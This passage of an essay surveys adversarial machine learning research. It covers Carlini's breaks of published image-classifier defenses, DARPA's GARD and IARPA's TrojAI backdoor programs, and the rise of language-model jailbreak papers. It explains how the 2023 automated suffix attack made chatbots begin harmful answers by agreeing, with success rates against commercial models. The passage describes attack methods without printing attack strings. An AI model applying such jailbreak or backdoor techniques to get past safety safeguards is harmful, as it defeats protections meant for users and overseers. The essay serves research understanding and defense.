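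The problem is also very hard. Even with large increases in data and computation, adversarial training has reached only 75% robust accuracy on tiny images with ten possible labels. Researchers may have left defense work because they tried many ideas and few worked. If so, they would have learned this sooner by using AutoAttack, which is different from being discouraged by it.

Strict norms also did not apply everywhere. IEEE S&P accepted defenses with impossible results in 2023 and 2024, long after the guidelines and AutoAttack were available. In June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation (2026)* proposed adding another step to adversarially trained networks, and tested it with older attacks and AutoAttack. Researchers therefore kept proposing empirical defenses, some carefully tested and some not. But the accepted papers with impossible results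 support Carlini's complaint, because they made the kind of claim he thought reviewers preferred.

The evidence that researchers came to favor certain kinds of defenses is stronger than the evidence that they left defense research. A test that is easy to run and a public ranking for one family of defenses give researchers a clear reason to work on that family. But other families had failed more often, so even this shift may have been sensible.

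### Data that could separate the two

ICLR's public reviews and decisions would be the best place to start. Researchers could label each defense paper by the attacker it assumes and the accuracy it claims, then compare acceptance rates before and after 2020. If Carlini is right, papers with narrow claims should be accepted less often than papers with broad claims and equally good experiments, and reviewers should object to limited scope more often than to failed tests. If difficulty is the main cause, reviewers should mostly reject defenses because an attack worked or the gain was too small.

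Counting defense submissions for later years and comparing them with Carlini's rough estimate from 2020 could also show whether fewer people were trying. A drop alone would fit either explanation, so the count should separate defenses that AutoAttack can test from those it cannot. If the effort of testing drives people away, submissions of defenses that AutoAttack cannot test should fall faster, even among ideas that nobody has broken.

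Researchers could also track people who published defenses between 2017 and 2019, compare those whose work was later broken with those whose work held up, and ask both groups why they stayed in defense research or left. The most direct test would be to attack narrow defenses that conferences rejected, using the threat models their developers had stated. If many survived, reviewers had turned away useful work, but if nearly all failed, the problem was harder than even the modest papers had claimed.

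## Who breaks published defenses, and what they gain

Few researchers regularly spend time testing other people's defenses. The attack itself often takes less time than the rest of the work. By May 2024, Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones.

### What breaking a defense involves

*Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) shows one complete break in 148 minutes, starting when Carlini first opened the code.

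The defense came from *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), which CCS had accepted for 2020. The defender deliberately trains a classifier to output a particular wrong label when an image contains a certain pattern of pixels, called a trapdoor. An attacker's search tends to find this easy route to a wrong label, and the resulting image produces signals inside the network much like the trapdoor's. A detector rejects images whose signals are too similar to the trapdoor's stored signature. Against six standard attacks, it caught at least 94% of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary images.

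Shan and colleagues gave Carlini their code before they released all of it. The table uses his timestamps. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, as in the membership inference tests.

| Minutes | What Carlini did | Detector's AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–26 | Read the code and set up his tools | |
| 26–59 | Wrote a standard attack and checked it against the paper | Same as in the paper |
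| 59–72 | Tuned the attack and slightly changed its goal | 0.40 |
| 74–116 | Split the attack into two modes | 0.25 |
| 125–142 | Adjusted settings and ran it longer | 0.017 |

He spent most of the first hour preparing and reproducing the original result. Without that check, he could not have told a weakness in the defense from a mistake of his own. The first successful attack then took 13 minutes.

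Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, explains the method. The first attack looked for a change $\delta$ that made this number as large as possible:

$$L(f(x+\delta),\,y) - \lambda\, s(x+\delta)$$

$L$ is again the classifier's loss, $s$ is the similarity to the trapdoor signature, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. A $\lambda$ of 8 worked, while 5 was too small and 10 was too large. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula and failed, and Carlini could not explain why. His second attack avoids choosing $\lambda$. While the classifier is right, each step changes the image to fool it without making the detector more likely to flag the image. Once the classifier is wrong, each step changes the image only to evade the detector.

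Carlini contacted Shan and colleagues after CCS accepted their paper, and they added a section about his attacks to the published version. They wrote that the attacks broke the basic defense. They also tried a repair that compares only a random 5% of the network's signals, which reduced one attack's success on handwritten digits from nearly 90% to 40%. In their view, the episode showed that "defense papers should work harder to include more rigorous, targeted adaptive attacks".

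Nine months after the repair, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) broke a version of the defense with randomized signatures, along with three other detectors. With the detector set to flag 5% of ordinary images, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from the 2% reported in the original paper to 100%. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues had converted the model to different software, which might have damaged it, so they asked the defense's developers to check the result. The developers confirmed it.

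### The symposium's 2023 paper

AI-Guardian, by Hong Zhu, Shengzhi Zhang and Kai Chen, appeared at IEEE S&P in 2023. It relies on a secret pattern, which the server writes over some of an image's pixels before classifying it. The developers have trained the model to shuffle its labels when it receives an image with this pattern, and the server then reverses the shuffle. Anyone may study the model itself, but without the secret they should not be able to fool the protected version. Zhu and colleagues argued that to get the secret, "attackers need to hack the server".

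*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) showed that an attacker can recover the defense's secret from the server's answers. The server overwrites some pixels with a pattern, and changing one of those pixels leaves the answer exactly the same, so comparing answers reveals which pixels the pattern covers. For a 28-by-28 image this takes 785 queries. Carlini trained 100 models with different secrets, and his attacks recovered every part of the secret each time. On the developers' own models, with a permitted change of 0.25 per pixel, 92% of attempts produced the wrong label he had chosen. The original AI-Guardian paper had claimed 98% robustness.

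Carlini picked this defense because a leading security conference had accepted it and because it was, in his words, "obviously insecure". Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded at most about 30% of the time with a limit of 2.0 on the change to an image (his later blog post says 2.5). A limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other, so a 30% success rate means their attack was faulty, as was the one in the Defense-GAN paper.

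The paper also reported that one attack on handwritten digits succeeded 20% of the time at a limit of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0, although a looser limit can only help an attacker. In another test, attackers who could replace the central 90% of an image succeeded less than 15% of the time. Carlini's blog post calls this result impossible, while his paper more carefully calls it exceptionally unlikely, since a model could in principle classify digits using only the edges of the image.

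Zhu and colleagues shared their code, commented on a draft of Carlini's paper and acknowledged that his attack worked. Carlini suggested that the research community, and the symposium in particular, should find better ways to catch papers with broken defenses, but the symposium accepted another one a year later.

### The gray image and the 2024 paper

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed filtering and reconstructing an image before classifying it. According to Carlini's post, the paper claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at a limit of 0.5, where the maximum is about 10% by the gray-square argument.

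To write the argument out, let $x$ be any test image and $g$ the gray one, in which every value is 0.5. No number between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so

$$\max_i |g_i - x_i| \le 0.5$$

The gray image is therefore a permitted version of every image in the test set. An attacker can send it every time without knowing anything about the model. The model can't tell which digit the image used to be. If it answers "7", it is right only for the sevens. This gives

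$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{share of test images with the label } f(g) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{10}$$

A better attack might push accuracy lower, but no defense can raise it above this ceiling. Randomness doesn't help, because a model that gives the gray image a different label each time is still right only about 10% of the time. If some digits are more common, the ceiling is the share of images that show the most common digit.

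The argument applies only when the limit on changes is 0.5, so it doesn't directly refute what Diallo and Patras claimed for smaller changes. But an attack that fails this badly at 0.5 is poor evidence that the defense works at 0.3.

Diallo and Patras did answer the complaint that accuracy rose under attack, from 83% to 94%. As Carlini reports it, they replied that the defense had removed noise from the images. Removing noise may well make images easier to classify, but an attacker is always free to leave an image alone. For any one image, if $c(\delta)$ is 1 when the model is right after change $\delta$ and 0 when it is wrong, then

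$$\min_{\delta} c(\delta) \le c(0)$$

Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the inputs unchanged. Doing so would have left accuracy at 83%, so the attack in the paper was weaker than no attack.

### Three versions, three one-line breaks

The first fault was a misuse of backward pass differentiable approximation, a 2018 technique for getting around steps that lack a useful gradient. Sabre's processing step had a useful gradient, but the evaluation code replaced that gradient with a bad approximation. Carlini removed the approximation by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%. He later said in *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the break took him an hour or two.

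Diallo and Patras replied that their released code was incomplete and published a new version. It contained a component that rounds pixel values, which their paper had not described. At a limit of 8/255, the code rounds to the nearest tenth, so 0.46 and 0.54 both become 0.5. Attacking this version did require the 2018 technique, which the evaluation had left out. Carlini added it by changing one line and broke this version too.

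They then told him that the defense needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks, asking for the code or at least a description. He also asked the symposium's program chairs for help, but after several exchanges with them he still didn't have the information. His seems to be the only public account of what the chairs did. On May 6, two weeks before the conference, he published his post.

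The third version of Sabre came out about a week after the conference opened. It changed about 300 lines of code, and Carlini broke it by disabling a single line. He added this break to his paper on Sabre, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), which he last revised on July 1.

Diallo and Patras said they left out the extra components because these were not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini did not object to bugs in released code, which are common, but he argued that the paper should describe any component the defense needs and that the defense should work without the rest. His argument seems right. The published paper is 19 pages long, and mentioning the rounding would have taken one sentence.

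The first attack took a couple of hours, but the dispute lasted more than two months. Someone deciding whether to test a defense therefore has to consider the time a dispute could take, which depends largely on how the defense's developers respond.

### Credit for one break and for many

Researchers broke the trapdoor defense twice, with very different rewards. Carlini described the first break in a short 2020 preprint about that one defense. The 2021 paper by Bryniarski and colleagues appeared at ICLR in 2022, although the preprint already contained its main idea, which was to take steps against the classifier that don't undo progress against the detector. The later paper developed this idea into a general method, named it and used it on four defenses. The 2018 and 2020 studies that each broke many defenses also appeared at leading conferences.

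Carlini's *List of Publications* gives arXiv as the only venue for the break of AI-Guardian and for a 2023 critique, written with Feldman and Nasr, that found major flaws in the evidence for a privacy method. The paper they criticized had won an outstanding paper award at ICML. Carlini has also won such awards, including one at ICML in 2024 for a paper on stealing part of a commercial language model, but that paper introduced a new kind of attack on a system people were using.

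The list doesn't show that conferences rejected the single breaks. Carlini has said that he typically writes a short paper, posts it on arXiv and moves on, so he may not have submitted them anywhere. He also agrees that researchers learn little from many of them. In the 2020 preprint he wrote that when ordinary gradient descent alone breaks a defense, the result shows little except that one idea doesn't work.

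The worse a defense's original evaluation was, the easier the defense is to break, and the less new science the break contains. Reviewers who look for novelty then have good reason to reject a paper on the break, even though users may most need a warning about the defense with the most obvious flaw. A researcher who wants credit would do better to collect several broken defenses and find something they have in common, but this takes longer and leaves each one unchallenged in the meantime.

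### What happens to citations after a break

Raw citation counts are a poor measure of whether a break has damaged a defense's reputation, because a paper that cites the defense as a failure counts the same as one that relies on it. A fair comparison would track yearly citations to the defense, starting before the break, alongside citations to the paper that broke it, and count how many later papers mention both. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for trapdoors, AI-Guardian or Sabre.

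Researchers sometimes cite the break of a defense and still treat that defense as a serious rival. Shan and colleagues cited breaks of two detectors, MagNet and a method based on local intrinsic dimensionality, and confirmed that the second failed against an attack with stronger settings. Their main comparison still used both as competitors to trapdoors. Trapdoors caught 97% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, while the other two caught 93% and 90%. This is weak evidence for trapdoors because the comparison used attacks that the broken detectors were not known to fail against.

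One paper can't show how common this is or how often later papers omit a break entirely, which would be worse for a reader new to the field.

### Why so few people do it

In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) wrote that he had coauthored more attacks on adversarial example defenses than everyone else combined. In the podcast interview, he narrowed the claim to the number of image classifier defenses broken, and said it was probably true as of about the year before. The claim also depends on what counts as a break. Using automated tests, Croce and Hein measured accuracies more than 10 percentage points below the published figures for 20 models, which many people would count as 20 breaks.

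The total is still small. If Carlini had broken about 30 published defenses and everyone else combined had broken fewer, the field had broken fewer than about 60 by his way of counting. In 2023 he estimated that researchers published hundreds of new defenses every year, so most have probably never faced an attack that an outsider designed specifically for them.

A lack of skill doesn't seem to be the main reason so few people break published defenses. Carlini thinks that hundreds or even thousands of people could do this work. Four undergraduates who had never worked on adversarial attacks co-wrote the 2021 paper, though he advised them. In the slides for his talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022), he complained that the field could not stop publishing defenses "that are broken by undergrads". He had GPT-4 write all the code for the 2023 attack on AI-Guardian. He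 was sure he could have written it faster himself, but that comparison is now out of date.

In the interview, Carlini suggested that others break fewer defenses partly because he enjoys the work and gets there first. A student who expects him to post an attack within weeks has little reason to start one. To change this, he made a standing offer in a 2024 post. The next time one of the four leading security conferences accepts a defense against adversarial examples, he will buy dinner for anyone who breaks it and sends him the attack before his own is on arXiv. He added that he would probably pay even if they came second, as long as the work was good and not a year late.

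The offer is friendly, and it removes some of the fear of losing a race. But a dinner doesn't help much with a job application or make up for the trouble a break can cause. Carlini wrote that several people he respects had tried to talk him out of publishing the post, and that he knew it would make him no friends.

In 2020 Ben Zhao, who helped develop the trapdoor defense, and his coauthors thanked Carlini for his time and wrote that they had learned much from him. By 2024 Carlini had helped break several of the group's defenses, including Glaze, which makes small changes to artists' pictures to stop people from training models on them. Carlini then wrote his side of the quarrel, saying that Zhao had criticized him on a public chat server with 15,000 members and believed Carlini did not care about improving security.

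They could also reasonably disagree about when to publish a break. Carlini argues that researchers should publish a break of Glaze immediately, because artists can't update pictures that others have already downloaded, and more artists come to rely on Glaze with every day of delay. Someone could reply that publication also shows would-be copiers how to bypass Glaze. Which harm is greater depends on how many artists would hear about the break and stop relying on Glaze, and how many copiers would have found the method anyway.

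### Do public breaks deter newcomers?

A public break might also discourage people from entering defense research. A doctoral student whose first major paper turns out to contain an impossible result could lose a job offer, and others who see this may choose a safer topic. The worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for or against it.

Carlini seems to take some care over whom he embarrasses. His 2024 post does not name Sabre or its developers, although the paper it points to does. He explained that he named Zhao because Zhao was a tenured full professor. Breaking defenses gave the four undergraduates a way into the field.

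Staying silent would also hurt newcomers, who could spend months building on a defense that doesn't work. Contacting the developers privately first, as Carlini did with trapdoors, can spare them some embarrassment and let them correct the paper before it appears. But this works only if they reply with something the attacker can test, and Carlini waited six weeks for that from Sabre's developers without getting it.

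## Research funding and shifts of attention, 2018 to 2026

Conferences give researchers little credit for testing each other's defenses, but a funder can pay for the tests directly. Two US government agencies did this by hiring some teams to build defenses and others to test them. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) instead supported individual professors. The National Science Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI companies also pay for robustness research, so the sums from the two agencies and Open Philanthropy are only part of the total.

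### DARPA's GARD program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early-stage research for the US military. DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program in February 2019, a year after Athalye and colleagues broke the ICLR defenses. DARPA (2019) illustrated the problem with an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described an arms race between attacks and defenses and said the field was growing pessimistic because defending seemed much harder than attacking.

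DARPA wanted theory, general defenses and a realistic way to test them. It would fund neither defenses against one specific attack nor small improvements to existing methods. Its call for general defenses resembles the demand for broad scope that Carlini criticized a year later. But DARPA also told teams to state which scenarios their defense could handle and where it failed, and to measure how much time, computation and energy it used. Those rules would suit a defense like the query monitor that Eykholt and colleagues tested, which slows attackers without stopping them.

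An organization with a contract to build defenses could not also work on the testbed. A separate government evaluator designed the test scenarios, and at least one scenario in each phase had to involve the physical world, for example stickers on a street sign. Every team building defenses had to work on images and either audio or video.

Intel and Georgia Tech led one GARD team, an effort Intel called "four-year, multimillion-dollar". Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built evaluation tools, which DARPA (2021) released publicly. The main tool, Armory, tests defenses against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. It draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that existed before GARD. Another tool is a set of images for studying printed patches that fool object detectors. Google Research added defenses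 it knew to be broken so that people could practice finding the flaws, which was a sensible response to the shortage of expert reviewers.

DARPA planned GARD as a 48-month program and told applicants to assume a start in December 2019. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the program was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it for fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025. DARPA gave some of the program's tools to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, and anyone can now install *Armory-library*, a version of its testbed.

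### What the targets required

DARPA set numerical targets for the defenses. Let $N$ be a model's accuracy with no attack and no defense, and $P$ its accuracy under attack with no defense. Let $B$ be its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, such as Madry's adversarial training, and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the new one. DARPA used two ratios:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{relative gain} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

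Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%. An existing defense brings it back to 40%, and a new one to 70%. The new defense has restored 60 of the 80 lost points, or 0.75. Its relative gain is 60/30, or 2, because it restores twice as much as the old one. The targets rose in each phase:

| Phase | Share restored | Relative gain, images | Relative gain, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
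| 1 (12 months) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 (18 months) | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 (18 months) | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

In the example, a defense with 86% accuracy under attack would meet the final target for the share of lost accuracy restored. To reach a relative gain of 3, it would need 100% accuracy under attack, even though the model gets only 90% without an attack. The final target for images was therefore realistic only where existing defenses restored less than a third of the lost accuracy. For sound and video, the target was realistic only where they restored 1% or less. A team could miss these targets because the existing defense was already fairly good.

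The best public results on CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of how ambitious GARD was. The record model from 2024 has 75.3% robust accuracy, Madry's has 44.0%, and the best undefended model classifies 99.5% of ordinary images correctly. If an attack reduces the undefended model's accuracy to zero, the record model restores 76% of the lost accuracy, 1.7 times as much as Madry's. It would meet one of GARD's second-phase targets for images and miss the other. DARPA asked for larger images and more varied attacks, which would probably make the targets harder to reach.

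Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said in 2024 that the program had built state-of-the-art defenses. This is hard to check because DARPA's summary, *GARD*, includes the testbed, the toolbox, the patch images and the practice defenses, but no scores against the targets.

### What independent testers could miss

One problem Carlini describes is that researchers gain nothing by breaking their own defenses. Separating the testers from the defenders addresses this, because a hired tester has no defense paper to lose. But both of DARPA's ratios depend on $M$, the accuracy of the defended model under attack, so they are reliable only if the attack is strong.

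DARPA used only published attacks and told teams not to develop new ones, though testers could adapt a published attack to a new scenario. It also planned to introduce white-box attacks only in the last phase, which began in month 31, whereas academic researchers usually start with them.

The ban on new attacks had some merit because it kept money meant for defenses from funding more attack papers, a result Zhang would welcome. Published techniques can also be enough, since Tramer and colleagues used them to break all 13 defenses they examined. But they had to study each defense to learn which technique would work and what to aim it at. A testbed that runs the same published attacks on every defense is a static test set, even if the people running it are independent.

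### IARPA's search for Trojans

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for work on a different threat, the Trojan or backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that a rare trigger in the input makes it misbehave. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their clothing. A Trojan could make it label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The model would otherwise work normally, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem.

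Teams in IARPA's TrojAI program built detectors that examine a finished model for Trojans. The agency posted their results on a public leaderboard, and at the end of each round a separate team analyzed where the detectors worked, according to IARPA.

Trojan detectors are easier to test independently than defenses against adversarial examples. Testers can plant the Trojans themselves, so they know which models have one and can count the detector's mistakes without searching for the worst possible input. However, the score shows only how well a detector finds Trojans like the planted ones. An attacker who knows how the detector works might design a Trojan that it misses.

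The program's results appeared in February 2026 in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026). The report highlights how common "natural" Trojans are, meaning weaknesses that nobody planted but that behave like a planted Trojan. They complicate scoring because testers may count a false alarm when a detector flags a model with a natural Trojan, even though an attacker could exploit the weakness.

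In the second phase, the teams also tried to remove Trojans. Reese told AFCEA, a US association for military communications and intelligence, that training a smaller model from the larger one was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". The method is related to defensive distillation, but its second network is smaller. Reese hoped that the program would eventually lead to a commercial antivirus product for AI models.

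### Grants to individual researchers

Open Philanthropy made much smaller awards. Nine of its three-year grants for robustness research add up to about $4.4 million, less than half of what the Pentagon requested for GARD's final year. At least two of these grants date from August 2021.

The largest of the nine grants was $1.43 million from Open Philanthropy to MIT for Madry's research. Open Philanthropy also gave the University of Washington $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt's work and Stanford $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras's. Schmidt and Tsipras had developed adversarial training with Madry in 2017. Together these three grants make up 56% of the total. At least one funder therefore gave substantial support to people who had built a defense that survived, which is some evidence against the idea that only attacks bring lasting rewards.

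Open Philanthropy funded both a researcher who broke defenses and one whose defense was broken. David Wagner, who had helped break the ten detectors and the ICLR defenses, received $330,000 for his work at Berkeley. One of the defenses he helped break was Cihang Xie's random resizing and padding. Xie later became a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Open Philanthropy supported his early-career research with $265,000. This is only one case, but it shows that having a defense publicly broken need not end a young researcher's career.

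The other four grants were between $320,000 and $343,235. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works with it, list two of them as awards to Carnegie Mellon for Aditi Raghunathan and Zico Kolter. The remaining two funded work by Shibani Santurkar at Stanford and Robin Jia at the University of Southern California, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* and *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*.

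With an ordinary research grant, the researchers usually decide how to test their own work. GARD used separate testers, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of whether this led to sounder defenses. Adversarial training can't answer the question because Madry and colleagues posted it before GARD began and before the dated grants. Papers usually acknowledge their funders, so someone could collect defenses from the same years under both kinds of funding, attack them all adaptively, and compare how far each falls below its published accuracy. Even then, any advantage for GARD's defenses could be due to DARPA choosing stronger teams to begin with.

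### When attention moved to language models

Rando and colleagues wrote in their position paper that adversarial machine learning had shifted toward language models, but exactly when is harder to say. Carlini's list of adversarial-example papers grew by an average of roughly 1,100 a year from 2013 to 2025, and the Waseda group's classifier then added more than twice that number in about a year. The jump may overstate recent growth, because the average includes early years when few people worked on the subject and the classifier may not choose the same papers as Carlini did. Neither count separates work on images from work on language models.

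Counting the arXiv papers each year that mention "adversarial example", "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" in their titles or abstracts would be more informative. It would still make the shift look more sudden than it was, because the last two terms were rarely used in this sense before 2022. Some earlier papers on fooling language models used the older vocabulary, and some recent ones still do.

The RobustBench leaderboard gives better evidence about defenses for images, though it covers only one family of them. Most of the fall in new entries between 2020 and 2023 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

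GARD was running during those years, and the grants from August 2021 covered much of the same period, so money for robustness was available while new entries became rarer. DARPA's 2019 call required work on images and made text, infrared and lidar optional, so it did not steer researchers toward language models either. GARD ended roughly when DARPA had planned, so we can infer little from its end about whether DARPA had lost interest in images after ChatGPT.

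Some public funding may have been a response to ChatGPT. DefenseScoop reported that the president's budget request for fiscal 2025 included an additional $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI. This is 31 times the last request for GARD, but AI Forward covers much more than attacks on models, so comparing the two doesn't show how spending on robustness changed.

### Why researchers moved

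Several researchers who had worked on image classifiers took up language models. Carlini and Tramer, who had worked together on breaking 13 defenses, later wrote a position paper on language models with Rando and Zhang. Kolter, Carlini and others published a widely cited automated jailbreak in 2023.

In his 2024 post, Carlini gave a reason for the field's change of subject. He wrote that between 2013 and 2016, researchers chose a few problems that looked manageable but proved very hard. Meanwhile, other people built models that worked well enough for companies to use. Adversarial examples had been "of only academic concern" while hardly anyone used the models, but now researchers also had to solve the harder problems that affected real products. He called this a mid-life crisis for the field.

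This explanation attributes the change of subject to usefulness rather than money. It fits the timing, since interest in the old benchmark was already falling when ChatGPT became a more important target. But researchers seldom write that they changed subjects for funding, and the success of language models also brought the laboratories money to hire them. The position paper lists Carlini and Rando at Anthropic, and Tramer and Zhang at ETH Zurich, a university. Researchers evidently did not need a job at a laboratory to change subjects, though having one may have made it easier.

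Many researchers could also keep their old topics. Three of the six problems in the position paper (poisoning with backdoors, membership inference, and making a model forget training data) come from earlier research on simpler models. Someone who had studied backdoors in image classifiers could study them in chatbots.

The evaluation methods were harder to transfer. GARD's ratios require a correct answer for every input, which an open-ended conversation doesn't have. Running known attacks automatically, as Armory does, would also miss a great deal. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do. Companies also often update their models without announcing it, so an outside team may be unable to repeat an earlier test on the same model. A new program with independent testers would need the companies' cooperation as well as a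 budget.

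## The growth of jailbreak papers since 2023

Researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models found that an attack paper took much less work. Athalye and colleagues had rebuilt the ICLR defenses before attacking them, but researchers could attack chatbots without rebuilding them because companies let anyone send them messages.

Sending jailbreak prompts also costs very little. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported that they could run a dozen jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests and score the 3,756 answers in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. They used one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and attacks that need many queries per request cost more, but a student with almost no budget can still get results.

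Ideas for jailbreaks are also easy to find. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues used 17 jailbreaks, some of which they took from social media and from websites that collect jailbreaks.

A researcher who has code for eight known jailbreaks can run it on a new model the day it is released and have a table of results by evening. If the company has blocked one of the eight, a small change may get around the block, which gives the researcher another result to report.

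A jailbreak paper can summarize its results in a single number, the attack success rate. A reviewer who has never tested a model's safeguards can still see that 92% is higher than 87%. But papers often defined success differently, which made such comparisons unfair.

### The attack of July 2023

Until mid-2023, people found most jailbreaks by trying different wordings by hand. Automated attacks had mostly failed, partly because text doesn't allow the tiny changes that work on images. An attacker can change a pixel value from 100 to 101, but can only keep a word or replace it.

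*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made automated attacks reliable. Its method uses the gradients of small open models to search for a string that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that begins this way usually goes on to comply. On Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, a single string worked on 84% of the requests held back for testing, compared with 35% for the best earlier method. On Vicuna, another open model, both methods reached 98%, so a test on Vicuna alone would have shown no improvement.

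More surprisingly, strings built on open models also worked on commercial chatbots, whose weights the team had never seen. The table gives success rates over 388 requests.

| Model | Request alone | With one string | With several strings, if any worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
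| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is a reasonable measure of the danger from an attacker who can keep trying, but it also shows how much the headline number depends on the counting rules. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues generated eight answers at a time and counted a success if any complied. If each answer has a 10% chance of complying, eight answers give a 57% chance of at least one success. The paper also gives two figures for GPT-4, 46.9% in a table and 53.6% in the text.

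Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing, and then released their code, so others could check the attack at once. On July 27, 2023, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he had tried one of the attack strings on ChatGPT and it had worked as described.

Zou and colleagues noted that people almost never use the best defenses against adversarial images in practice, because they require too much computation, reduce accuracy on ordinary images and are narrow in scope. They wondered whether the arms race over language models would go the same way, and thought the precedent was a reason to look for alternatives to repairing finished models.

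Their code and test requests also gave other researchers a method to improve on and a score to beat. *Claudini* (2026) lists more than 30 methods descended from the attack, or about one a month. The count is loose, since at least one of these methods dates from 2021. It also covers only one branch of jailbreak research and leaves out attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request.

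### Rando's case against more jailbreak papers

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post for ICLR's blog track, Rando argued that most new jailbreak papers no longer taught anyone much. He compared them to entries in the ImageNet competition, a yearly contest to classify the same collection of photographs more accurately. In his view, jailbreak researchers were competing for slightly higher success rates and had stopped trying to understand why models fail.

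The comparison is a little unfair to ImageNet, which helped convince researchers that deep neural networks worked. A more accurate classifier is also useful in itself, whereas a more successful jailbreak is useful to researchers mainly for what they learn about the model. Rando had some evidence that they learned little from the small gains. Researchers testing a model's robustness still used the original 2023 attack and ignored its slightly better successors.

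His other comparison was with buffer overflows, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there, which may let an attacker take control of the program. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* argues that after a well-known paper explained how to exploit the flaw, security researchers did not write hundreds of papers that each exploited it again. The papers that mattered introduced a fundamentally new kind of exploit or a defense. One such defense, the stack canary, places a known value next to the vulnerable memory so that the program can stop if the value changes.

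This history supports Rando, but it also suggests why his advice is hard to follow. People kept finding buffer overflows in individual programs for decades. They could report each one to the software's maker and get it listed in a public catalog of vulnerabilities, which gave them credit without a paper. Someone who finds an ordinary jailbreak has fewer ways to get credit for it, and so has more reason to write a paper.

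Rando asked researchers to decide, before starting a project, whether they expected to find a new vulnerability or only a better attack on a known one. He thought a main conference should accept a jailbreak paper if it broke a model or defense that people claimed was robust, or if it studied a new kind of system, such as an agent that acts for its user. The target should be a model that its developer has trained to resist jailbreaks, and the requests should clearly violate the developer's rules. The results on Vicuna support the condition about the target, because two attacks that looked equally good on Vicuna differed greatly on Llama 2.

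He would turn down another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request, since researchers already know that both can work. He also saw little value in showing that a small change to an attack defeats the patch against it, because everyone knows such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

It can be hard to tell a new vulnerability from a better attack in advance, as the 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues shows. They wrote that its main elements had already existed in very similar forms, and that their search differed from an older method, AutoPrompt, by a "seemingly minor change". A reviewer who applied Rando's rule to their description of the method might have dismissed it as a better AutoPrompt. The attack was important because of its results on commercial chatbots, which nobody could have known before running the experiment.

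The ICLR Blogposts version of the post includes replies Rando had collected. One was that researchers judge their own work poorly and tend to believe their paper is the one worth writing. He agreed, and suggested talking to colleagues and outside reviewers while planning a project. But if authors overrate their own papers, a post asking them to examine their motives will mostly discourage those who are already careful, whereas reviewers could apply his tests to everyone.

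Colleagues also told Rando that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepted this, though he thought beginners should work on more promising problems where they could. The argument is strongest for students, who can learn how to run an experiment by improving a known attack. But they would learn the same things from a workshop paper or a class project, so the argument doesn't show that a leading conference has to publish the result.

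Another reply was that models were getting harder to jailbreak. Rando agreed that they were in practice, but attributed most of the progress to closed commercial systems with many components, which outsiders cannot easily examine.

A student who follows his advice and gives up an easy jailbreak paper loses a publication, while everyone shares the benefit of a less crowded field.

### How researchers overstated success

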